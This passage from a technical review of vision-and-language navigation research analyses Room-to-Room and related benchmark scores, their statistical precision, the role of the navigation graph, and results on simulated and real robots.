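Joining instructions remains common. The benchmark *VLNVerse* (2025) links several instructions into one task with multiple stages. *SeqWalker* joins pairs of R2R-derived routes, then uses one language model to merge the two instructions into a coherent text and a second model to add details from pictures taken along the way.

Agents still did worse on joined routes than on single ones. In unseen buildings, success fell from 28% to 20% for the ETPNav agent and from 36% to 30% for *SeqWalker*'s own agent. Rewriting the instructions makes them smoother but loses the main advantage of joining, which is that the length changes while the language stays the same. All the agents had also trained on joined routes before they were tested, so the results do not show whether skill on short routes transfers to longer ones.

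For the most recent agents, RxR's longer routes are no longer harder than R2R's. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Progress*, list success rates on versions of both datasets without the navigation graph. These are some of the rates in unseen buildings:

| Agent | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| CMA, an early agent | 41.0 | 26.5 |
| NaVILA | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| DualVLN | 64.3 | 61.4 |
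| CorrectNav | 65.1 | 69.3 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, one camera | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues | 67.5 | 69.6 |

RxR's detailed instructions may now help agents more than the extra distance hurts them. In the study by Wang, Montgomery and colleagues, people also did slightly better with RxR's instructions than with R2R's. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained their agent on both datasets, so its RxR score is not evidence that an agent can learn to follow longer routes from short ones alone.

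That agent also works in steps. A general-purpose AI model divides the instruction into steps, and a smaller model carries out each one. When the smaller model stops, the general-purpose model uses the images to check whether the step is complete. If the agent has strayed, it returns to the last confirmed place and tries again.

Dividing the instruction raised success on RxR from 62.5% to 67.9% but barely changed it on R2R, from 67.0% to 66.7%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute this difference partly to R2R's shorter, simpler routes. Adding the checks and returns raised success to 69.6% on RxR and 67.5% on R2R.

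Their training method offers another explanation, which they also mention. The smaller model was trained on whole R2R instructions but divided RxR instructions, so whole RxR instructions and divided R2R instructions were both unfamiliar to it when it was tested. Dividing the instructions could therefore have helped on RxR as much because the format was familiar as because the routes were long. Training the smaller model on whole and divided instructions from both datasets would help separate the two explanations.

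## Rising Room-to-Room scores and what they show

Success on R2R's val unseen split rose from 22% in 2018 to 86% in December 2024, which is about the same as the human success rate on the test set. The table shows some of the steps, mostly with figures collected in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Each agent had one attempt per instruction and had not visited the buildings before.

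DUET (2022) is an agent that keeps a map of the places it has seen and can return to any of them in a single decision. ScaleVLN (2023) and the self-refining data flywheel, or SRDF (2024), are methods for machine-generating millions of training instructions. Success rates are percentages, and SPL is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent or method | Main change | Val seen | Val unseen | Gap | Test | Test SPL |
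|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | First trained agent | 39 | 22 | 17 | 20 | – |
| Fried and colleagues | Panoramic choices, machine-written instructions | 66 | 36 | 30 | 35 | 28 |
| Tan and colleagues | Environmental dropout | 62 | 52 | 10 | 51 | 47 |
| VLN BERT | Network pretrained on images and text | 72 | 63 | 9 | 63 | 57 |
| DUET | Map of places seen | 79 | 72 | 7 | 69 | 59 |
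| ScaleVLN | 1,291 more buildings | 81 | 81 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| SRDF | Better machine-written instructions | 87 | 86 | 1 | 85 | 78 |
| People | | – | – | – | 86 | 76 |

The last two methods both train DUET, so the rise from 72% to 86% came from training data and stronger image encoders, not a new agent design. Agents also became better at stopping in the right place. On the test set, the first agent succeeded in about three-quarters of the episodes in which it came within 3 m of the goal. With SRDF, the share was 96%, the same as for people.

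### More training buildings

When Anderson and colleagues introduced R2R, they noted that Matterport3D's 90 buildings were a tiny fraction of the more than 700,000 building scans that already existed. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* introduced ScaleVLN, which adds 1,291 buildings from two other public collections, HM3D and Gibson. These buildings have about 150,000 m² of walkable floor, compared with 20,000 m² in R2R's training buildings.

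These collections had no navigation graphs or instructions, so the group made both automatically. A program scattered points over the walkable floor, merged neighbouring points into viewpoints and linked viewpoints that had a clear route between them. A neural network repaired holes and distortions in the images, which came from 3D models. The program then collected the shortest paths with three to five viewpoints between start and goal, and the group used Tan and colleagues' speaker model to generate an instruction for each one.

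Paths with three to five intermediate viewpoints have four to six edges, the same range as R2R's. ScaleVLN therefore greatly increases the variety of buildings but keeps R2R's shortest-path rule and narrow range of lengths. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, its 4.9 million instructions also use only 172 different words, compared with about 3,100 in R2R's training set.

To find out whether buildings or instructions mattered more, the ScaleVLN group varied both, using only the HM3D buildings. Success rates are in per cent:

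| Extra buildings | Extra instructions | Val seen | Val unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| 200 | 0.7 million | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| 400 | 0.7 million | 83.0 | 75.2 |
| 800 | 0.7 million | 83.4 | 76.3 |
| 800 | 1.4 million | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| 800 | 2.9 million | 79.2 | 76.6 |

Using four times as many buildings with the same number of instructions raised success on val unseen by 1.4 points, while using four times as many instructions with the same number of buildings raised it by 0.3 points. The group concludes that buildings matter more, which is plausible, but both differences are within the sampling error.

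The additional instructions narrowed the seen-unseen gap from 7.1 points to 2.7, but almost entirely by lowering the val seen score. A later change narrowed the gap further while raising both scores. The agent normally finished its training on R2R's human instructions alone. When the group kept the HM3D instructions in this final stage, success rose from 76.6% to 79.1% on val unseen and from 79.2% to 80.0% on val seen.

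The ScaleVLN paper reports that the gap between success rates on val seen and val unseen fell to less than 1 point. But val seen has only 340 paths, so at 81% success the gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and its true size could be several points. That is still much smaller than the 30-point gap of 2018.

Training on more buildings helped even a simple agent. The group trained a version of Anderson and colleagues' first design, with newer image features, on machine-written instructions for either R2R's own buildings or the ScaleVLN buildings. With the ScaleVLN buildings, success rose from 37.3% to 47.5% on val unseen and fell from 58.2% to 49.9% on val seen. The gap between the two splits shrank by 18.5 points, 10.2 of which came from better performance in unseen buildings.

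### Better instructions

SRDF uses an agent, DUET, to check machine-written instructions. A language model that accepts images learns to write instructions by training on R2R's human-written ones, then writes new ones for routes in R2R's training buildings and 800 HM3D buildings. DUET trains on these new instructions and tries to follow them. If its route matches the one an instruction was written for, the instruction was probably accurate.

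Wang, Li and colleagues train the instruction-writing model on instructions that pass a strict version of this test. Instructions with an nDTW of at least 0.9 stay in the agent's training set, and the improved model writes replacements for the rest. After three rounds, they had about 20 million instructions with a vocabulary of more than 10,000 words.

The check is imperfect on R2R's short, direct routes, because an agent may take the right path even if the middle of the instruction is wrong. But there is some evidence that it works. The group used its first instruction generator to describe the 783 val unseen paths, then used the agent to pick the best 400 descriptions. These were closer to the human instructions than the full set was, on three measures of text similarity.

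Replacing ScaleVLN's instruction writer with SRDF's first one raised success on val unseen from 78.6% to 82.4%, and two more rounds raised it to 84.4%. The buildings and image encoder stayed the same, but the number of instructions per route increased. A comparison within R2R's own buildings used the same number per route for SRDF's instructions and an older machine-written set. With one instruction per route, success was 73.9% with SRDF's instructions and 71.9% with the older set. With six, the figures were 76.9% and 72.8%.

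The quality of training instructions can matter more than their number. Agents trained only on ScaleVLN's 4.9 million instructions had a 63.9% success rate on val unseen, slightly below the 65.9% for agents trained only on R2R's 14,000 human instructions, although ScaleVLN covers far more buildings. Better training instructions therefore explain part of the rise in R2R scores. This doesn't establish that agents follow every step of an instruction, because accurate descriptions of the goal would also raise scores.

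### Results since 2024

In their 2026 survey, Wang, Sheng and colleagues still cite SRDF for success rates above 85% in unseen buildings. Several newer agents that use the navigation graph score lower. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress (2026)* reports 81% on val seen, 77% on val unseen and 74% on the test set. Its agent estimates how much of the instruction it has carried out so that it doesn't match its surroundings with steps it has finished.

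*P3Nav* (2026) reports 76% on val unseen and names BEVBert, at 75%, as the previous best. *Run, Ruminate, and Regulate* (2025) reports a 2-point gain on val unseen over the agents in its comparison and treats GridMM, also at 75%, as the state of the art. ScaleVLN, which used additional training buildings, had already reached 81% in 2023. Leaving out such agents can be a fair way to test a new design, but "previous best" then doesn't mean the highest published score.

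Some recent work improves the training method instead. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation (2026)* trains agents with reinforcement learning. Its version of DUET scored 2 points higher in success rate and 3 points higher in SPL than the original on both val unseen and the test set. The method also raised the ScaleVLN agent's SPL by 3 points, which would bring it to about 73 on val unseen, compared with 79 for SRDF.

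### Searching and exploring first

An R2R score also depends on how much the agent may look around before its final attempt. In a single run, the agent follows the instruction once and every detour counts. With beam search, it compares many candidate routes and picks one. The next table compares the two settings on the test set for three agents. The two newer agents, AirBert and Lily, learned partly from images outside Matterport3D.

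| Agent | Single run, success | Single run, SPL | Beam search, success | Beam search, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fried and colleagues | 35 | 28 | 53.5 | 1 |
| AirBert | 62 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| Lily | 72 | 60 | 78 | 1 |

Beam search raised the success rate by 18.5 percentage points for the oldest agent, 16 for AirBert and only 6 for Lily, because better agents pick good routes without it. ScaleVLN's agent reached 80% in a single run, higher than every beam-search entry on the public leaderboard in July 2023.

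SPL penalises the extra distance travelled in beam search, but not exploration before the test. One agent on the leaderboard, which had explored the test buildings beforehand, succeeded in 70% of episodes, with an SPL of 68. Its successful routes were nearly as short as possible, so the earlier exploration cannot have counted towards their length. A reader who sees only these two scores might think the agent was exceptionally efficient in a building new to it.

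### Choosing a direction or turning step by step

Most agents in the R2R record have a panoramic action space. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* tests how much this matters for a modern model by training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters.

One version uses low-level commands like those of the first R2R agents, and the other chooses among directions in a panoramic view. Both learn only by imitating the correct routes.

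| Version | Val seen | Val unseen | Test | Actions per val unseen path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level | 35 | 27 | 26 | 13.4 |
| Panoramic | 50 | 38 | 41 | 6.0 |

The 11-point difference in success rate on val unseen is almost the same as the one Fried and colleagues found in 2018 with a much smaller network, so a simpler interface evidently still helps a larger model.

The number of decisions probably explains much of it. When the study placed each version on the correct route and asked for the next action, both were right 73% of the time. If mistakes were independent, the chance of getting every action right would be

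0.73^6.0 = 15% for the panoramic version, and 0.73^13.4 = 1.5% for the low-level version.

The measured rates on val unseen were 15% and 3%. The low-level version has more than twice as many chances to make an error, although the panoramic version may also benefit from its wider view.

Both versions scored far below DUET, which reached 72% on val unseen in 2022. The study suggests this may be partly because they were trained only by imitation and had no component to represent how the images relate in space. General knowledge from pretraining was not enough for a high R2R score.

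### How precise a score of 80% is

R2R papers often report gains of one or two points, so the sampling error matters. For a success rate p measured in n independent trials, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The result depends on what counts as a trial:

| Assumption | Standard error at 80% success |
|---|---|
| All 2,349 val unseen instructions are independent | 0.8 points |
| Only the 783 paths are independent | 1.4 points |
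| Success also varies between the 11 buildings, with a standard deviation of 8 points | 2.8 points |

The last row assumes that buildings are equal in size and that their success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. The 8-point figure is reasonable given the wide range of building scores that Li and colleagues found for one agent. With 11 buildings, this variation adds an error of 8/√11, or 2.4 points, which combines with about 1.4 points from the paths. The combined error applies when researchers use val unseen to estimate success in new buildings generally.

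Comparing two agents on the same paths is more precise, because both face the same difficult buildings. Suppose that on 15% of the paths, one agent succeeds and the other fails. With 783 paths, the difference between their scores then has a standard error of about √(0.15/783), or 1.4 points. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, but the rise from 22% to 86% is far too large to be due to chance.

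### Years of testing in the same 11 buildings

Researchers have used val unseen since 2017 to choose designs, training settings and versions of their agents. Choosing the version with the highest score can itself inflate the reported result. If someone tests ten equally good versions and the errors in their scores are independent, each with a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest-scoring version will appear about 2.2 points better than it really is. In practice the inflation should be smaller, because the versions tend to fail on the same paths.

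R2R's test set, which has secret goals and 18 other buildings, offers a partial check on whether reusing val unseen has inflated scores. Success on the test set was 1 point lower than on val unseen for both ScaleVLN and SRDF, and 3 points lower for DUET. The test paths may also be slightly harder, as the random agent's scores suggest. Reuse has therefore probably inflated scores by a few points at most. But the test buildings come from the same collection of tidy, well-photographed interiors, so comparing the two sets cannot show whether designers have adapted their agents to that kind of building.

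Some researchers now avoid using val unseen to choose which version of an agent to test. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output (2026)*, which tests an agent without the navigation graph, selects the agent's trained version and settings using episodes from the training buildings, then tests it on val unseen. It also reports a range for each score, such as 53.3% ± 1.4 for success rate.

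Large pretrained models may also have encountered R2R's validation instructions and reference paths, which are public, before any navigation training. SRDF's agent probably didn't benefit much from any such exposure, because it scored almost as well on the test set, where the goals are secret (85%), as on val unseen (86%). This comparison can't be made for a model tested only on val unseen, such as the general-purpose model in the study by Dai and colleagues.

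Rewording the instructions can help to detect memorised text. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* includes a test with four new versions of each of 200 instructions. One keeps the original style, one is terse, one is colloquial and one describes the landmarks differently. A model that depends on exact sentences should do worse on these, but one that has memorised the buildings might not, so testing for that requires new buildings as well. GSA-R2R (2025) extends R2R to more kinds of building and more styles of instruction, so researchers can use it to vary both.

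### Whether agents have passed people

On the test set, SRDF's agent has a higher SPL than people (78 compared with 76) but a slightly lower success rate (85% compared with 86%). Wang, Li and colleagues describe this result as significantly surpassing human performance, but the claim applies only to SPL, and the evidence for it there is modest.

Anderson and colleagues measured human performance only once. They used 1,390 instructions, and there are 1,391 test paths, so they may have used one instruction per path. If all successful routes were equally efficient, the variation between success and failure alone would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for the human SPL and about 0.9 for the agent's. If the two scores are also independent, their difference has a standard error of at least 1.2 points. A lead of 2 points could therefore be due to chance, especially as both scores are rounded.

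The agent's advantage also comes from taking shorter routes, not from reaching the goal more often. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average efficiency of 0.92 for the agent's successful routes and 0.88 for people's. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* points out that people saw only the view ahead of them, while the agent saw the full panorama. The agent had also trained on millions of short, direct paths.

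Whether an agent has reached human level also depends on which human score is used. On R2R's val unseen paths, SRDF's agent scores 11 points higher than the people in the study by Wang, Montgomery and colleagues. On RxR's English instructions, it succeeded in 78.8% of val unseen episodes, about the same as the people in that study but well below the 93.9% that RxR's creators report for people. A claim of human-level performance on R2R or RxR means little unless the people and the agent have the same instructions, views and number of attempts.

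### Whether high scorers follow the instructions

R4R is a harder test for agents that do well on R2R, and researchers still use it, for example in *3D Gaussian Map with Open-Set Semantic Grouping for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026). The table gives results on R4R's val unseen split. HAMT is the agent from *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, and VER (2024) builds a 3D representation of its surroundings. The last column is SDTW divided by the success rate.

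| Agent or method | Success | CLS | nDTW | SDTW | Average nDTW in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 2020 | 30.2 | 44.4 | 37 | 17.5 | 58 |
| HAMT, 2021 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 50.3 | 31.8 | 71 |
| VER, 2024 | 47.0 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 33.0 | 70 |
| SRDF, 2024 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 44.6 | 69 |

SRDF's agent had a success rate 17.4 percentage points higher than VER's, but its CLS was the same and its nDTW only 2.5 points higher. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the gain on R4R to better step-by-step instruction following. The scores partly support this, since the agent succeeded while following the route reasonably closely in more episodes. But in the episodes where they succeed, agents have followed the route about equally closely since 2021.

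One possible reason is that DUET can go back to earlier places, so it may reach more goals after detours that lower CLS and nDTW. The average distance walked on R4R would help settle this. R4R also remains harder than two separate R2R tasks. An agent with an 86% chance of success on each half would complete both about 74% of the time. That is 10 points more than SRDF's success rate on R4R, even though R4R requires reaching only the final goal.

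Another comparison suggests that agents do use detailed directions. REVERIE reuses R2R's routes but describes only the goal object. These are the success rates on val unseen:

| Method | R2R | REVERIE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 72 | 47 | 25 |
| ScaleVLN | 81 | 57 | 24 |
| SRDF | 86 | 60 | 26 |

Agents scored about 25 points higher when they had directions for the route than when they had to find an object. The comparison is only rough, because the agents were trained separately for each dataset and finding an object may be harder in other ways. But the difference hardly changed from 2022 to 2024, while success on both datasets rose by 13 or 14 points. Much of the progress may therefore have come from skills that both tasks need, such as recognising rooms and searching efficiently, and less from following each step more accurately.

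## The same instructions without the navigation graph

The best agents on Room-to-Room (R2R) succeed in about 86% of unseen episodes, but the navigation graph gives them a short list of open directions, error-free movement and their exact position. Krantz and colleagues argue that this reduces the task to "visually-guided graph search."

VLN-CE (vision-and-language navigation in continuous environments) removes the navigation graph and places agents inside Matterport3D's 3D models. An agent has a forward-facing colour and depth camera and moves in small steps and turns. It can stand anywhere on the open floor and receives no information about its location.

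### Moving the paths off the graph

Krantz and colleagues kept R2R's instructions but had to match each viewpoint to the nearest spot on the floor where the agent, modelled as a cylinder 1.5 m tall and 0.2 m wide, could stand. Taking the nearest surface failed for 73% of viewpoints because the cameras were on tripods, and the nearest surface was often a ceiling or the top of some furniture. They placed 98.3% of viewpoints by searching straight down from the camera and making corrections by hand.

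A path was kept if a route-planning program could follow it, coming within 0.5 m of each viewpoint in turn. Of about 5,800 training and validation paths, 4,475 (77%) met this test. About a fifth of the rejected paths included a viewpoint with nowhere to stand. The others crossed a hole in the 3D model, or a spot where someone had moved a chair or closed a door between photographs.

Losing these paths hardly changed the difficulty. In *Sim-2-Sim Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Krantz and Lee (2022) found that the same graph-based agent succeeded in 61% of all val unseen episodes and 60% of those that remained.

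Removing the graph made a much bigger difference, even to an agent that learns nothing. An agent that picks a random direction and takes 37 steps forward (9.25 m) succeeds in 3% of VLN-CE's val unseen episodes, while R2R's random agent succeeds in 16.3%. The R2R agent has the small advantage of turning when it cannot go ahead, whereas the VLN-CE agent keeps pushing against the wall.

### What the list of directions is worth

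The best agent that Krantz and colleagues trained, CMA, uses cross-modal attention to connect words with images. It succeeded in 32% of val unseen episodes in VLN-CE. To compare it with graph-based agents, they matched its routes to the nearest viewpoints and submitted them to the R2R test server. CMA scored 24%, against 43% for Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching, which has a similar design.

Comparing Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching with CMA exaggerates the effect of the graph. About a fifth of R2R's paths are impossible to walk in VLN-CE, and matching routes to viewpoints introduces errors. Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching also receives a full panorama, while CMA receives only a forward view.

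Hong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments*, ran a cleaner test. They gave a version of CMA panoramic views throughout and varied two things: whether it received the graph's list of open directions, and whether it jumped to the next viewpoint or moved 0.25 m at a time. They also rebuilt the graph so that every viewpoint stood on open floor. Success rates are in per cent:

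| List of directions | Movement | Val seen | Val unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jumps | 41.5 | 39.3 |
| Yes | Small steps | 46.3 | 37.7 |
| No | Jumps | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| No | Small steps | 29.5 | 27.3 |

In unseen buildings, the list of directions raised success by 10 or 11 points, while jumping raised it by only 1 or 2. Jumping may not have helped at all, because VLN-CE has only roughly 600 val unseen paths left, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. In seen buildings, jumping lowered success by 5 or 6 points. The graph therefore helped this agent mainly by giving it directions to choose from, rather than by making travel perfect.

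### Predicting the missing waypoints

If the graph helps mainly by listing the places an agent can go next, an agent without a graph could try to predict that list. The system of Hong, Wang and colleagues takes 12 colour and depth images covering the full circle around the agent. A network trained on the graphs of R2R's 61 training buildings then estimates how likely each nearby spot is to be a waypoint, across 120 directions and 12 distances up to 3 m. The system keeps up to five of the highest-scoring spots, and the agent chooses one and walks there in small steps. In unseen buildings, about 80% of the predicted waypoints were in open space.

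The group tested the system with CMA and with the stronger agent VLN BERT. These are their success rates in unseen buildings:

| Source of directions | CMA | VLN BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Graph in training and testing | 39.3 | 48.9 |
| Graph in training, predictions in testing | 33.5 | 39.9 |
| Predictions in both | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Predictions in both, with varied positions in training | 40.8 | 45.2 |
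| No list, small steps only | 27.3 | 23.2 |

Training with predicted waypoints recovered 85% of the performance that CMA had lost without the graph, and 77% of what VLN BERT had lost. Varying the waypoints' positions during training raised CMA slightly above its score on the graph. The agent trained on the graph had no such variation, so this doesn't mean that predicted waypoints are better than the real graph.

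Krantz and Lee moved VLN BERT from the graph to VLN-CE one change at a time, which gives the best account of where the points go. Their waypoint predictor uses a laser scan as well as colour images. Success rates are for unseen buildings:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All R2R paths to the surviving paths | 61 | 60 |
| Photographs to images of the 3D models, agent retrained | 61 | 60 |
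| Jumps to ideal small steps | 60 | 60 |
| Ideal steps to a realistic navigation program | 60 | 55 |
| Graph's directions to the same directions rounded to a grid | 55 | 49 |
| Rounded directions to predicted ones, agent retrained | 49 | 43 |

Walking lowered the score by 5 points, and finding waypoints lowered it by 12. Half of that 12-point drop came from rounding the true waypoints to steps of 0.2 m and 7.5 degrees, before the system predicted anything.

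Stairs may be part of the reason, since a flat grid does not record height. In VLN-CE, the final agent succeeded in 19% of episodes with a height change of more than 1 m and 48% of the others. On the graph, the success rate was higher for episodes with a large height change (68%) than for the others (57%). Viewpoints on stairs have few links, so the agent has few moves to choose from there. Krantz and Lee estimate that solving the stairs problem would recover 6 points.

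Image quality mattered more in buildings the agent had trained in. Before retraining, switching from photographs to images of the 3D models lowered success from 72% to 62% on val seen, but only from 61% to 58% on val unseen. The seen-unseen gap shrank from 11 points to 4 even though the agent did worse on both. The agent had probably learned the exact appearance of its training buildings, which helped only while the images stayed the same.

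### Scores without the graph in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the continuous version of R2R have risen quickly. In their survey, Wang, Sheng and colleagues give 36% on val unseen for a 2021 agent, 44% for VLN BERT with predicted waypoints and 57% for ETPNav, which also builds a map as it moves. They list 61% for JanusVLN and 66% on the test set for CLASH, which combines a small navigation model with a large general-purpose one. An agent by Zhou, Wang and colleagues reached 67.5% on val unseen.

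JanusVLN chooses small movements directly from a single colour camera, so an agent no longer needs a list of waypoints to score fairly high. JanusVLN also uses a much larger pretrained model and far more training data than the agents of 2022.

The best of these scores is still about 19 points below the 86% reached on the graph. The general-purpose model that Dai and colleagues tested comes much closer, at 81.3%, but on only 100 instructions. A run on all of val unseen would show whether the gap is really that small.

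### Simulated robots that can fall

VLN-CE barely models the agent's body. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLN-PE, which simulates the physics of legged and wheeled robots following R2R instructions. Volunteers repaired holes in the simulated floors where a robot's foot could get stuck. The group also removed routes with stairs because the walking software could not handle them reliably, leaving 1,347 val unseen instructions.

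On a simulated humanoid, without further training, a simple sequence-to-sequence agent's score dropped 10 points to 15.0%, CMA's dropped 16 points to 16.0%, and that of NaVid, a video model with 7 billion parameters, dropped 18 points to 22.4%. The paper's introduction gives the relative drop as 34%, but these figures imply relative drops of 40% to 50%.

Walking accounts for only about 6 of the 16 points CMA lost, since CMA scored 21.7% when the humanoid moved instantly to each new position instead of walking. The other 10 came from differences such as camera height, the new simulator's images and the removal of routes with stairs.

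Camera height alone made a small but noticeable difference. A CMA agent with less training scored 10.3% when trained with a camera at 1.2 m, and 13.6% when trained with one at 1.8 m to match the humanoid. On a four-legged robot, whose camera is about 0.5 m from the ground, the better-trained CMA agent scored 4.7%. An agent trained on data from that robot scored 17.0%, so a low camera does not by itself make the task impossible.

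Training with the robot's movements also helped. After training with smooth, instant movement, CMA had a success rate of 21.3% when tested with the same movement and 13.5% when the robot had to walk. Training on data from the walking robot raised the walking success rate to 18.8%. In a test of 14 episodes with a real four-legged robot, CMA succeeded once before training in VLN-PE and four times afterwards. This is encouraging, but 14 episodes are far too few to measure the improvement.

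### Real robots

The office experiment by Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues shows a similar pattern. With a map and graph, the robot's success rate was about 9 percentage points lower than in simulation. The robot's cheaper camera accounted for about 4 of those points, even after the group had trained the agent with random colour changes. The group attributes the other 5 mainly to the robot seeing its surroundings from slightly wrong positions.

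Removing the map and graph lowered performance by another 24.3 points, mostly because the waypoint predictor made mistakes. It missed narrow gaps between bookshelves and sent the robot towards a spiral staircase.

The robot also followed the described route less closely. Average nDTW in successful episodes, calculated from SDTW, was 82 in simulation with the robot's camera, but 61 on the robot with a map. Some of this difference may be harmless, since a robot must curve around furniture while the reference path runs straight from viewpoint to viewpoint.

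Wang, Sheng and colleagues ran a broader test of CLASH and JanusVLN, using one wheeled robot in ten places that were new to both systems, including laboratories, libraries, cafés, homes and a garden. In each place, both systems attempted each of ten instructions once, from the same starting positions. The robot's camera was 1.5 m high by default, and the models ran on a remote server connected to the robot over Wi-Fi.

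Seventy of the instructions were step-by-step directions like R2R's. Twenty described a need, such as being tired and wanting to go to the bed, and ten told the robot to turn back partway. An episode ended at the first collision. The table gives percentages, with the figures for R2R-style instructions calculated from the other rates:

| | CLASH | JanusVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 66 | 61 |
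| Success on the robot, all instructions | 51 | 22 |
| R2R-style instructions | 63 | 21 |
| Instructions describing a need | 35 | 25 |
| Instructions to turn back | 0 | 20 |
| Episodes with a collision | 7 | 51 |

On R2R-style instructions, CLASH came within 3 points of its simulated score, less than the standard error of about 6 points, while JanusVLN lost 40 points. Collisions explain much of the difference between them. Assuming every collision counted as a failure, CLASH succeeded in 55% of its collision-free episodes and JanusVLN in 45%, although the routes without collisions may also have been easier.

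CLASH used a 360-degree camera and a laser scanner that helped its robot map the surroundings and avoid obstacles. JanusVLN had a single forward-facing colour camera. Because their equipment was so different, the survey warns against attributing the difference in results to how the systems choose their actions.

CLASH also did much worse when the instruction did not spell out the route, and it failed all ten instructions to turn back. R2R's shortest paths never require turning back, which may have contributed, but the survey attributes these failures more to trouble with stopping. Many of these instructions had no clear cue for where to stop, and the robot often passed the goal and kept going. The two groups had only 20 and ten episodes, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

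R2R's 3 m threshold also counted some wrong stops as successes. A robot told to go out of a door, for example, could stop just inside it and still be within 3 m of the goal. When the survey required the robot to stop in a place that fitted the instruction, CLASH's success rate fell from 51% to 37% and JanusVLN's from 22% to 17%.

### Whether the rankings carry over

An agent that outperforms another on the navigation graph does not always outperform it without the graph. Hong, Wang and colleagues found that VLN BERT led CMA by 9.6 points on the graph but trailed it by 4.1 when both had to move in small steps without a list of directions to choose from. VLN BERT led again when both agents had predicted waypoints. It had been pretrained to choose among the graph's directions, so its advantage depended partly on having that choice.

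Moving from VLN-CE to a simulated humanoid left the three agents tested by Wang, Xia and colleagues in the same order. However, changing the lighting or the building could upset a close ranking. They compared NaVid with RDP, a new agent that predicts several movements at once:

| Setting on the humanoid | NaVid | RDP |
|---|---|---|
| R2R buildings, bright light | 22.4 | 22.0 |
| R2R buildings, dim light | 10.0 | 22.3 |
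| Synthetic homes | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| Scanned laboratory | 5.8 | 26.8 |

NaVid relies on colour images, while RDP also uses depth, which does not depend on lighting. RDP had trained on R2R in this simulator and NaVid had not, so the table does not isolate the value of depth. Neither had trained in the synthetic homes or the laboratory. Equal scores in R2R's buildings under good light evidently do little to predict how two agents will compare elsewhere.

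Newer agents may also rank differently from one test to another. *HumanoidVLN* (2026) tests four models on four simulated humanoids between 1.17 m and 1.80 m tall. JanusVLN has the highest average success rate, at 43.6%. DualVLN does worse than JanusVLN on this test but scores about 3 points higher on the continuous version of R2R. That 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the scores come from separate studies.

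CLASH led JanusVLN by 5 points in simulation and by 29 points on the real robot. The simulated scores correctly predicted which system would do better on the robot, but not by how much.

### The case for keeping the graph

Defenders of the graph say it is a deliberate simplification. Robots already have software for tracking their position and moving short distances, so a benchmark can leave those problems out and focus on language and vision. Krantz and colleagues accept that choosing nearby waypoints may be the right job for a language-guided agent, but point out that the software it would rely on is far from perfect.

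The experiments support the defence as it applies to movement. VLN BERT performed no worse when it moved in ideal small steps. When it had a map and graph, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues' robot travelled 1.3 km in the office without a collision or a failed move between viewpoints. The test used only one building, but the office had several gaps less than a metre wide.

The defence is weaker for the list of directions, because working out which directions are open is itself a visual task. Hong, Wang and colleagues also tested CMA choosing among panoramic views without a list of open directions. It succeeded in 32.0% of unseen episodes, compared with 27.3% when it chose individual turns and steps and 37.7% when it had the graph's list. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from choosing among panoramic views, which any robot with a panoramic camera could do, and the rest came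 from the graph's information about the building.

R2R scores on the graph are therefore useful for comparing how well agents match instructions to a given set of options. They are also relevant to a robot in a building that someone has already mapped and marked with waypoints, but they are a poor guide to how often a robot would succeed in a building without such a map.
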